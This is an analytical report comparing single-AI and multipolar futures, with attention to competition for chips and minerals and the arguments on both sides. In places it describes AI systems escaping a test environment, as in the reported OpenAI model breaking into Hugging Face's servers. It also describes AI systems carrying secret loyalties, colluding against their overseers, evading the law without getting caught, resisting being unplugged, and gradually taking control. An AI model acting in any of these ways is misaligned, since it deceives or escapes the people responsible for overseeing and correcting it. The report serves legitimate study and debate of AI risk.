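# Many Rival AI Systems or One: Competition for Chips and Minerals and Its Effect on Risk

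## What it means to have many AI systems or one

Writers on the future of AI disagree about how many powerful AI systems the world will end up with and which number would be safer. There might be one system, or one owner of such systems, that nobody else can resist. Or there might be many systems, with separate owners who compete for customers, computer chips and the minerals that go into chips.

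Most people know the idea of a single AI system from James Cameron's *Terminator* films, in which a military computer network named Skynet becomes self-aware, treats humanity as a threat and provokes a nuclear war that kills three billion people. The name returned to the news in July 2026, after an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kellman and Bahr, in *James Cameron tried to warn us* (2026), reported that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for 22 July, though they added that nothing like the Skynet of the films is at hand. Skynet is a poor guide to how one system would differ from many, because it is also hostile and outside human control. A single dominant system could be friendly or do exactly what its owner says, and a hostile system could have a dozen rivals.

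### Singleton and multipolar

The usual term for the single case is "singleton", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency has at least the power to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory.

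Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship as well as a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human). Bostrom even allowed for a moral code that enough people adopt and can enforce on the rest. A singleton could also contain a great variety of independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back but nobody dares to hold back alone. His first example is arms races.

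In debates about AI, "singleton" mostly has the narrower meaning of one AI system, or its owner, that no rival can challenge. The textbook site AI Safety Book defines an AI singleton as an AI with "decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and humans". Leaving out the owner seems a mistake, because a government whose AI obeyed it perfectly and defeated everyone else's would be as hard to challenge as an AI that obeyed nobody.

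The opposite case is a multipolar world. The loosest definition is in LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a reference page on a discussion forum, which covers any scenario where no single AI or agent takes over the world. That would include a world with no powerful AI. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, adds that the systems must have different goals, each must hold only part of the power, and none may be able to destroy or control another. The arrangement must also last for a significant time, though not forever. This report uses a definition close to Wu's, in which a world is multipolar if several AI systems or their owners hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. One giant with fifty weak competitors would not qualify, even if the giant fell short of being a singleton.

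The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the two outcomes unipolar and multipolar. "The polarity problem" is their name for working out how likely the unipolar outcome is once at least one power-seeking AI of general ability exists.

A multipolar world could contain anything from a handful of large AI systems to an enormous population of them. A handful would watch one another, much like the few big firms in an oligopoly. In an enormous population, no single system would matter much, and the systems would trade and compete as small firms do in an open market or as organisms do in an ecosystem. Game theory suits the handful because it follows the choices of particular players. Economics and evolutionary biology suit the population better because they track what happens to large numbers on average. The number of systems also matters in practice, because the heads of five companies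 can meet and agree to slow down, while it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for five million independent systems.

### Many owners, many models, many copies

The number of AI systems depends on whether one counts owners, models or running copies. Owners are the companies or states that decide what the systems do. A model is a large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted in training. It is stored as a file, and a data centre can run thousands of copies of it at once, each doing a different job. A copy that works through a long task by itself, using tools, is called an agent.

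There can be many more AI models than companies that own them. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 44 major models that four companies had released in 2026 by 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. The total also depends on what counts as a separate model. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 under separate names, but according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), they are the same underlying model and differ only in that Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

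Suppose OpenAI runs five thousand copies of one of its models to look for faults in the company's software. The agents would look like many separate systems, because they would divide up the work, send one another messages and check one another's results. But they would all run on the same trained weights and belong to one company. If no rival could resist that company, the agents would together make up a singleton. Bostrom's remark about variety inside a singleton covers this case.

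Conversely, a single AI can leave power divided among many parties. Katja Grace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that the copies of one AI might together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone control of the world, because different parties might control different copies. A developer could sell versions of its model to a range of organisations, each adapted to the buyer's goals. Grace wrote that in a sense the one AI would have taken over, but the actual agents would be acting on behalf of much of society. She thought this was the usual outcome for a new technology. However, a flaw in the shared model could still show up in every buyer's copy at once.

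People arguing about safety therefore often mean different things by "many systems". Some want many owners, so that no person or company rules the rest. Others want to keep one design error from making every system fail, which depends on having many different models, since extra copies of the same model do not help.

### The developers at the frontier in late 2026

A frontier developer is a company or state project whose best model is at or near the highest capability yet reached. By late 2026 the clearest cases were American companies, three of which released new flagship models within ten days of each other in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Google added three models to its Gemini 4 series between 10 and 18 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published on 17 November, presented Astra as the company's new frontier model for the hardest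 projects. Meta is the fourth American company in this group, though some counts leave it out. TecAdmin refers to three big US labs, and *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers.

Chan and Castillo (2026), in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S*, named Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and Alibaba as the leading Chinese AI companies. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, Z.ai the GLM models and Alibaba the Qwen models. Mistral in France and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States also train large models.

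Whether the Chinese companies count as frontier developers depends on how close to the best model a developer has to be. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 65 in late November and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta came in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap looks smaller when measured in time. Tom's Hardware cited a September estimate that open models, the type that most Chinese developers release, were three to six months behind the best, and suggested that the lag might now grow to about nine months. Some of the apparent widening may be due to a recent change in Artificial Analysis's method, since the Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added. Only ten weeks earlier, Chan and Castillo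 had described China as rapidly closing the gap, and the lead among the American companies has changed hands repeatedly since 2023, so any such ranking goes out of date fast. A fair count of the owners at or near the frontier at the end of 2026 runs from three to about eight.

### From ore to model

All of these companies depend on compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity that train AI models and run them.

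The supply chain for compute starts with mining companies, which dig up ore, and refiners, which turn it into metals pure enough for electronics, such as copper, tungsten and gallium. These two groups compete for deposits and customers. States also compete for secure access to critical minerals, the raw materials that a state lists as essential to its economy or security and whose supply could be cut off. Chip designers compete for buyers and for space in the few factories that can make advanced processors. The American company Nvidia designs the processors that AI developers most want, and Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative. Data-centre operators install processors in large numbers and supply them with power and cooling, and AI developers compete to buy or rent that capacity. According to an analyst in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese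 SI models* (2026), Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on foreign data centres full of Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been building systems with Huawei. Finally, developers compete for users of their models.

Governments can step in at any point along this chain. Their main tool is the export control, a rule that bans the sale of a good or technology abroad or requires a licence for it. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended these controls from selling chips to renting them out. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, explains that the rule's licensing requirements limit how much computing power Chinese companies can use from advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Export controls have the most effect at a chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers that one of them can stop everyone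 further down the chain.

The competitors for chips and minerals are companies and states, and so far AI systems hardly ever take part. A model does not own the chips it runs on or bid for gallium. When two developers want the same data centre, their executives settle it through payment or legal action. Rivalry between the AI systems themselves is still mostly a prediction.

### Two positions and six questions

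Two more ideas come up throughout the debate. Recursive self-improvement means that each generation of AI systems speeds up the research that produces the next, better one. Developers already test for early signs of it. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates "high" on this ability, according to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to defeat or subdue all rivals. The holder is not yet a singleton, because it still has to use the advantage. Even an impressive lead may not be decisive. Wu's example is the atomic bomb, which the United States had before the Soviet Union did, but which did not give it control of the world.

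On one view, many rivals are safer than one system. If no system or owner can overpower the others, a failure in one place leaves the others working, and people keep some ability to bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favor this view. On the opposing view, rivalry is itself the danger, because competitors hurry and nobody can make them all stop. Bostrom's paper contains early forms of both arguments. He counted an end to arms races among the benefits of a singleton, but warned that if a singleton goes bad, "all the eggs are in one basket".

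The two sides part on six questions:

1. Could one developer pull ahead of the rest? If recursive self-improvement can turn a lead of a few months into a decisive strategic advantage, a multipolar world may be only a stage on the way to a singleton.
2. What does competition for chips do? Scarce chips might hold everyone back, or they might hand the lead to whoever controls the supply.
3. What does competition for minerals do? The countries that refine metals are often not the ones that design chips, so each may have something to threaten the other with.
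4. Does a larger number of rivals mean less safety? This concerns fragmentation, the division of the industry among more competing developers, and its effect on the care that each of them takes.
5. Would rival AI systems restrain one another? They might instead collude, that is, act together against the people who set them to compete or to keep watch.
6. Does rivalry between states make war more likely, for instance because one government fears that another is about to gain a lead it could never reverse?

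## The case that many rivals are safer than one

Defenders of a multipolar world argue that a singleton would be worse, or at least that people have examined its dangers less closely. Few of them call a multipolar world safe. In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Allison Duettmann lists its serious risks, including the spread of biological and cyber weapons to many actors and the constant danger that one rival attempts a takeover. She concludes only that many rivals might be the lesser evil. Duettmann runs the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that spends three to five million dollars a year on grants for the kind of technology she recommends.

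The economist Robin Hanson thought about futures with many competing digital minds earlier than most. In *The Age of Em*, he describes an economy in which enormous numbers of computer copies of human brains compete for work, though he offers this more as a forecast than as a hope. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, do recommend spreading AI widely, for quite different reasons.

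### Room to try again

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. If a misaligned system becomes a singleton, nobody can replace it, so its developers have to get alignment right before they have seen a system like it. If many systems hold comparable power, a misaligned one is still dangerous, but people can study what went wrong and build the next one differently. The next one will probably be more capable, so it will soon displace the faulty one.

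Engineers rarely get a new technology right without feedback, and when they do, they have much better theory than alignment researchers do. The history of language models supports this. Hardly anyone in 2015 expected AI to take its present form, and a team told then to make GPT-4 safe would not have known where to begin. By the time GPT-4 existed, developers had spent years on trial and error with weaker models and had methods that worked reasonably well.

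This carries over to much stronger systems only if people survive the first bad failure and notice it. If a system hides its goals, people learn nothing from it until late. Developers also use existing models to write code and training data for new ones, so a flaw could pass from one generation to the next.

The number of owners matters less than whether somebody builds a system that nobody can switch off or outmatch, because after that there are no more attempts to learn from. One company without rivals could build a long series of weak systems and learn from each. Rivals help only if they keep every system from becoming that powerful.

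### No single ruler

The most popular argument concerns power. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Zuckerberg argued that safety depends on a balance in which people and institutions with competing interests check one another. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argued, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He thinks the most dangerous course is for a leading developer to train powerful models and keep them for itself, however responsible its reasons sound.

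Duettmann also argues that if one body holds ultimate power, ambitious people will fight for control of it, and the ruthless ones will have an advantage. The founders' good intentions may therefore matter little after a few changes of leadership.

The extreme case is a coup, which has always needed soldiers, police and officials to go along and could fail if enough of them refused. AI systems that did those jobs would remove this obstacle. They might also have secret loyalties, appearing to behave normally while covertly serving someone else. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that such a loyalty would be easier to install undetected if only one project existed, because fewer outsiders would have the expertise to find it. Competing developers also have to sell their best systems to keep their customers, which stops any of them from getting too far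 ahead of everyone else.

### One Western project or several

Forethought, a research group, raised these points in response to plans to merge the West's work on AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work) into a single project close to the American government. Its paper compares such a merger with keeping several projects, in terms of racing, security and power.

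A merger would end the race between Western companies, but it might improve safety only modestly, because teams inside one project can race too and regulation could slow separate companies down. Competition also helps safety somewhat, because it gives companies reason to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible than their rivals.

Pooling all American compute in one project could have good or bad effects on the race with China. The United States might gain a longer lead and be able to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. A big project would also be more bureaucratic, and politicians who had created it to beat China would find it hard to order a pause.

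A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more government help in guarding them. But it would also attract more serious attacks, possibly sooner. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined.

Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. It would remove the competitors and tie the remaining project closely to the government, because a president can work more closely with one project than with five. Good design could reduce this effect, for example by giving many companies the right to adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and by legally forbidding the project to lobby or to buy media companies. But these limits would rest on policy, and a project that had become powerful enough could ignore them, whereas a company with rivals cannot escape the pressure to keep up with them.

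The paper concludes, with a great deal of doubt, that merging is "probably net bad". Much depends on how likely one thinks an AI takeover is. The paper puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50% could accept most of the paper's reasoning and still want the merger if it reduced that risk even slightly. The paper also treats slower innovation mainly as a threat to the American lead, but for anyone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast, slowing down would be the reason to merge.

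Rising training costs point to fewer AI projects but not necessarily to one, according to Forethought. Supporters of a merger sometimes argue that these costs will bring one about anyway, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. To keep the leader from getting too far ahead, a government could require it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

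The debate has since widened from Western projects to international ones. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether governments should develop AGI together, and what the best workable joint project would look like. Shared control by several states would partly address the worry about a single ruler, but anyone seeking sole control would still have only one project to capture. Forethought published the series unfinished and does not plan to continue it.

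### A handful of giants

An obvious objection to the argument from power is that a few giant owners are still an oligopoly. The roughly three to eight owners at or near the frontier might well expose one another's plots but still agree to keep prices high, shut out newcomers and resist regulation. Several of them also answer to the same government, which could give them all the same order.

How much this matters depends on what the rivals are meant to achieve. Two or three capable competitors may be enough to uncover a secret loyalty, but they are far too few for the balance that Zuckerberg's essay calls for, in which individuals hold more of the power than companies and governments do. He proposes giving everyone a personal AI agent and releasing some models openly, so that anyone can run and modify them. But an agent on Meta's servers would still depend on Meta. Chan and Ortutay (2026),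 in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quoted Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who agrees that open models are important but thinks only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's.

Zuckerberg's view closely fits his company's interests. Meta released an open model, Muse Glimmer, on the day the essay appeared. Chan and Ortutay noted that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company that is behind has much to gain if the leaders are not allowed to keep their best models to themselves. It also gains if developers are allowed to train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation, which the essay defends. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", which brings Meta $59.36 billion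 a quarter.

These points don't refute the argument, but they make Meta a good test of it. Zuckerberg wrote that nobody, including him, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, and that Meta's board would have to approve the safety criteria for new models. He also acknowledged that he controls the company, and that much control usually lets a founder replace the board.

### Less reason to race

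One argument for having many rivals is that it removes a developer's best excuse for cutting corners. If the first developer to reach some level of AI will rule the world, every month a careful developer spends on testing raises the chance that a careless one gets there first. Delay matters much less if no lead can become a decisive strategic advantage, because a developer that finishes six months late loses customers but can try again.

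However, developers act on what they believe about the race, and they may believe that second place is fatal even if it is not. Second place also doesn't have to be fatal to make them hurry. The industry already has several strong competitors, yet Zuckerberg's essay, which argues for many rivals, calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" and warns that delaying American releases by a month could let foreign models race ahead.

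The same essay also describes a race that could be fatal to lose. Once AI systems can improve themselves, Zuckerberg writes, any developer that does not devote a lot of compute to this will fall behind. A self-improving system with a fraction of the world's compute might then become more powerful than everyone else combined. He suggests that several developers could reach this stage at about the same time and keep one another in check, while using most of their compute for their customers' goals. But each would have to keep pace with the others to maintain this balance, so each would still have a strong reason to hurry.

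Fear of a singleton can lead developers to race. Even a developer with no hope of coming first might speed up, because a close second leaves the winner less time to turn its lead into control. The argument for less racing therefore holds only if developers are already confident that nobody can win outright and trust their rivals to think so too.

### Different values and different mistakes

Another argument is that no single system could be good for everyone. People want incompatible things, as Zuckerberg points out, so a lone superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others'. Duettmann worries that it would do so permanently. She also expects a dominant institution to stagnate. Her example is institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, which she thinks have expanded their mission at the expense of progress.

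However, a singleton as Bostrom defined it could leave room for many ways of life, and the values of a handful of companies, four of them based in California, are a poor sample of humanity's. Zuckerberg proposes aligning each agent with its user instead of its maker. He claims that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise such agents, alignment with individuals will have been solved. This does not follow, because people adopt many products that work against their interests, and some faults might appear only when a system has the power to act on them.

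The argument from different mistakes seems stronger, but it depends on how many systems must be misaligned to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that five developers each build a very powerful system, and that each system independently has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned. The chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and the chance that all five are is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. With a single developer, both figures would be 10%. Five developers are therefore about four times as dangerous as one if a single misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, but ten thousand times safer if every system must be misaligned.

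Real systems are not independent. Their developers share methods, data and suppliers, which makes it more likely that all the systems fail together. But good systems might not have to contain a bad one alone. If two powerful systems of different design came into conflict, people who could not defeat either one might still decide the outcome by taking a side.

More developers may also find more mistakes. Duettmann expects a single organisation to spend less than a whole industry would on red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. Even extensive testing by companies has often missed problems that the public found after release. She also draws a lesson from seL4, a small operating-system core that gives each program only the access it needs, so that an attacker who breaks into one part cannot reach the others. It held up in a challenge run by DARPA, the American military's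 research agency. But seL4 is a single piece of software that every program on the machine has to obey, so it could equally well be a model for a central authority with narrow powers.

### Technology that favours defence

Which estimate is closer to the truth, 41% or one in 100,000, depends on whether one attacker can overwhelm many defenders. Societies survive despite violent criminals because everyone else can usually contain them. That would change if any criminal could cheaply make a weapon that nobody could stop.

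In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes working on this balance directly. The name stands for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means that inventors should speed up technologies that protect people ahead of those that help attackers, and "decentralised" means that the protection should not depend on a central authority. He thinks the two belong together because free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest. Spreading AI without improving defences might therefore produce the dictator that its supporters want to avoid.

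His main example is a pandemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring has caught earlier outbreaks in time, and filters already clean the air in most buildings. When a new virus gets through, people download an update that lets their pocket air testers recognise it. About 60% of them wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough for the disease to die out. Nobody has to order a lockdown, and the response works whether or not the people or AI systems in charge are good.

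Buterin has a background in this kind of technology. The essay traces d/acc to the values behind Ethereum, and several of d/acc's defensive tools are cryptographic methods that Ethereum's developers also use. Buterin, Hanson and Dourado (2024) discussed d/acc at an Ethereum conference in *d/acc closing panel*.

The proposal assumes that inventors can make defence easier than attack in every field that matters. Computer security is the most hopeful case. Zuckerberg argues that if everyone has a superintelligent security expert, defenders will find and repair faults everywhere, and he points out that Hugging Face used openly available models to patch its systems after the break-in. Eventually AI might write provably secure software. Biology looks harder, because a vaccine has to reach millions of people after a pathogen has already spread, and Zuckerberg himself recommends more humility there.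 Explosives clearly favour the attacker, since blowing up a building takes far less effort than making one that withstands the blast.

Installing air filters and rewriting the world's software also takes time, which Buterin considers the best objection to his idea. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, people must slow down the dangerous technologies as well as speed up the good ones. His first suggestion is legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. A company in Hugging Face's position would then have a strong reason to secure its servers beforehand.

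If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Each industrial AI chip might need fresh signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, and would stop working if any of the three refused. The signatures would cover every device at once, so nobody could keep a favoured country's chips running while shutting down the rest. The three bodies could not use this power to build or direct an AI, but they would have central power over every large AI developer in the world, even though Buterin's aim is to keep power decentralised.

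## The case that rivalry is itself the danger

Buterin's compute brake is needed only if competing developers can't stop by themselves. Critics of a multipolar world think they can't, and that things could go badly wrong without anyone intending harm. People might lose their say over the future even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks, because owners who give up some human supervision gain an advantage over those who keep it.

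*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists "gradual aligned AGI takeover" separately from takeover by misaligned AI. The two dangers rest on different assumptions, so expecting alignment research to succeed gives little reason to dismiss the gradual one. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) assumes a fairly mild future, in which power stays with many governments and companies, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has insatiable goals. Bales still thinks that harms such as unemployment, disinformation and the spread of weapons could worsen one another until they amount to a catastrophe, though he claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study.

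### Selection among systems and firms

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the theory of evolution to AI. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, each generation resembles the last, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions can hold without genes, and one of Hendrycks's examples is the web browser. Internet Explorer became slow and insecure, its users left, and Microsoft replaced it with a browser that uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, the rival that beat it.

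AI systems meet the three conditions as well. Companies adapt them to different jobs, developers build new models from the designs and data of old ones, and customers abandon the weaker products. Traits can also pass between rivals by accident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company.

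In Hendrycks's main scenario, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, and others tell theirs not to get caught. Even if the second kind of agent rarely breaks the law, it has every option that law-abiding agents have and a few more, so it earns more on average, and its owner expands or finds imitators. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help a system spread at the expense of others, even if the system has no selfish intentions. For example, an AI that a company has built into its daily operations will outlast one that is easy to unplug, whether or not anyone planned it.

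He thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later programs taught themselves and play much better, but their decisions are far harder to explain. This shows that developers will trade transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that the AI systems that win the competition will be selfish, since people chose these programs for being good at what people wanted.

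Firms face the same pressure as AI systems. Suppose two firms start with equal capital and both earn 20% a year. The first reinvests all its earnings. The second reinvests 90% and spends the rest on people, in ways that don't help it grow. The first then grows by 20% a year and the second by 18%. After 10 years, the first has grown to 1.2¹⁰ = 6.19 times its original size and the second to 1.18¹⁰ = 5.23 times, so the first holds 54% of their combined capital. After 30 years, they have grown 237-fold and 143-fold, and the first firm's share is 62%.

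The second firm loses share slowly, and at this rate would take more than 270 years to fall to 1% of the total. A more generous firm that reinvested only half its returns would have a 30% share after 10 years and 7% after 30. These results depend on the number of rounds of reinvestment, however, not the number of years. If firms run by AI could earn 20% a month, 30 rounds would take two and a half years. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become extremely short, perhaps a matter of minutes, though a company still needs years to build a power station or a chip factory.

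Hendrycks bases the argument on the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes in a population:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, the fraction of returns that a firm spends on people, and w is the factor by which the firm grows in a year. A bar and E both denote averages weighted by each firm's capital. The first term measures selection and is negative if firms that spend more on people grow more slowly. The second term covers firms' changes to their own policies. In the example no firm changes its policy, and the average fraction falls from 5% to 4.96% in the first year and to 3.8% after 30 years.

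The second term matters for AI because systems that start out aligned might not stay aligned. They will keep learning, largely from one another, and most possible changes in their values would move them away from human interests. A population of well-meaning systems could therefore become misaligned even if no selfish system outgrew them. But the second term can also be positive. If the two firms raised their spending on people by an average of 0.04 percentage points a year, for instance because customers or regulators insisted, the increase would cancel out the effect of selection.

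### Handing over decisions

According to Kulveit and colleagues, most institutions have served people reasonably well largely because they could not work without them. About 60% of American national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People visibly steer institutions by voting and boycotting, but the constant need for human work may influence institutions more. That need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a modern economy without it.

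The need for human workers could disappear through a series of sensible decisions. A company lets an AI system choose its suppliers, with an employee checking each order. Its competitors do the same. After a year without a mistake, the checks look like a waste of money, so one company drops them. That makes it faster than its competitors, so they have to drop theirs too. Later, companies give the system a budget and the power to hire. Employers also pay taxes on human workers and must follow safety and minimum-wage laws, while software comes with few such costs. Young people who expect a job to disappear stop training for it, which leaves fewer people able to take the work back.

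People might get little warning from wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. During the rise, anyone who wanted to stop automation would have to argue against something that was raising pay.

Governments would be under similar pressure. A state depends less on its citizens' earnings if it taxes AI companies, and less on their cooperation if it automates its police. Military competition is the hardest pressure to resist. In Hendrycks's example, leaders who are certain to lose a war unless they give their weapons more autonomy might well accept what they estimate to be a 10% chance of losing control of those weapons.

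Countries that depend on oil revenue give some idea of how a government behaves when it does not need its citizens' taxes. The rulers of Saudi Arabia and Oman have used oil money to keep citizens fairly comfortable without giving them much political power. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process), groups both countries with Venezuela and claims that most citizens of all three live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their citizens' situation resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people may live better than before but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet even basic needs.

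Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI risk, described the most extreme version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He gave several scenarios in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. In one, the "production web", automated companies prefer to trade with each other because the deals go through faster. Eventually they supply one another with everything they need and no longer depend on people as workers or customers. People cannot agree on when to slow the process down, and the companies have no commercial reason to protect humanity.

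The term in Critch's title refers to a process whose outcome hardly depends on who carries it out. He gives wars and economies as examples. Replacing one ruthless company with a scrupulous one would change little, because another company would take the business that the scrupulous one turned down. Kulveit and colleagues quote a later estimate by Critch of a 50% chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. This figure is his personal judgement, and his argument doesn't support such a precise estimate.

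The story also doesn't explain why a company whose AI obeys its shareholders would do anything they object to. Such a company can automate as completely as any other, join the web, trade just as efficiently and pay out the profits. If people are harmed, either the systems are less obedient than they seem or the victims own no shares. The second possibility is realistic enough, since most people own few shares or none, but it looks more like extreme inequality than like humanity losing control.

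People can also delegate to AI without being disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "disempowerment" only for cases in which people have lost their influence and permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. By this standard, an automated economy disempowers nobody as long as people could still change its rules. Critics of such an economy have to show why people would lose that ability too. Their best answer is that the police, courts and civil service would be automating at the same time.

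### Bidding against people

If companies and states let AI systems control their budgets, the systems would bid against households for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues warn that prices could rise until people could no longer afford necessities such as food and heating, even if entertainment became nearly free and the economy produced more of almost everything else. People could also lose supply chains they depend on if serving them were no longer profitable.

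The two firms from the earlier example show how this could happen. After 30 years the second firm still spends a tenth of its returns on people, and it has grown so much that this sum is 143 times what it was at the start. Over the same period, the combined capital of the two firms has grown to 190 times its starting level. The money spent on people buys far more of the goods whose supply can grow, but less of anything in fixed supply whose price keeps pace with capital. If that is true of land, the money buys only about three quarters as much land as before.

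Land is the clearest case because nobody can make much more of it. When copper or electricity becomes expensive, companies open mines and build power stations, and better technology might lower the price again. But mines take years to open, so a sudden surge in demand could cause hardship. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, who considered the worse possibility that people might become too weak to defend their property rights, so that owning land would not help them.

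The usual answer to all of this is that people can own the AI companies. A company that outbids them for farmland would then also make them richer, and humanity could live on its investments. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, an essay by Beren Millidge, grants that this is possible but doubts that it would last. It cites the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Aristocrats who lost political power did not usually go hungry, which makes the comparison less alarming than it looks. However, they lived among people who still needed land and food, and laws that other humans enforced protected them.

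### Fewer developers, one project or common rules

Hendrycks also describes a hopeful scenario, which he considers highly improbable, in which a single company discovers how to build human-level AI that benefits everyone. It sells the AI at a price that discourages others from developing their own, and its researchers are trustworthy and are not corrupted by power. Reducing the number of developers would achieve part of this. Selection would have fewer designs to act on, and limits would be easier to agree on, but customers would have less choice and might pay more.

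But selection also operates among the customers. Ten thousand firms that rent the same model can still compete by giving it looser instructions, unless its developer imposes the same limits on all of them. Developers that compete for those customers have a reason not to impose such limits.

One supervised project could impose such limits, since its customers could not switch to a rival. But the project would concentrate power in the way Forethought fears, and a single error could reach every user. It would also have to be worldwide, or countries would put the same pressure on one another that companies do now.

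Common rules would bind all the owners while leaving them separate. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own or trade, and taxing AI revenue to support people. If a law made both firms in the example spend 10% of their returns on people, each would keep its 50% share. After 30 years, however, each would be 143 times its original size instead of 237, or about 40% smaller than if both had reinvested everything. A country that rejected the law would pull ahead just as the first firm did. The more a rule costs, the more there is to gain from evading it, so Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps.

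Redistribution also gives the state leverage over citizens who live on its payments, and takes away the leverage they had over it. *Position* bases its case for urgency on a similar worry, that governments might soon have no reason to pass a token tax for their citizens' benefit.

Someone would also have to make very capable systems follow the rules. Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition in which AI systems, with human help, would stop any one of them from seizing power. The coalition could not do this if one system were stronger than all the others together, and it would be disastrous if the coalition turned against people. He acknowledges that keeping the coalition dependent on people would be hard, because they would have little to offer it and would slow it down.

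### Law, profits and time

Companies already face many of these temptations, and the law restrains them. A company has to weigh the gain from cheating against the penalty and the chance of getting caught, and governments can raise both the penalty and the chance. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a corporate form for AI agents, answers fears of gradual disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can direct money to those who lose their jobs.

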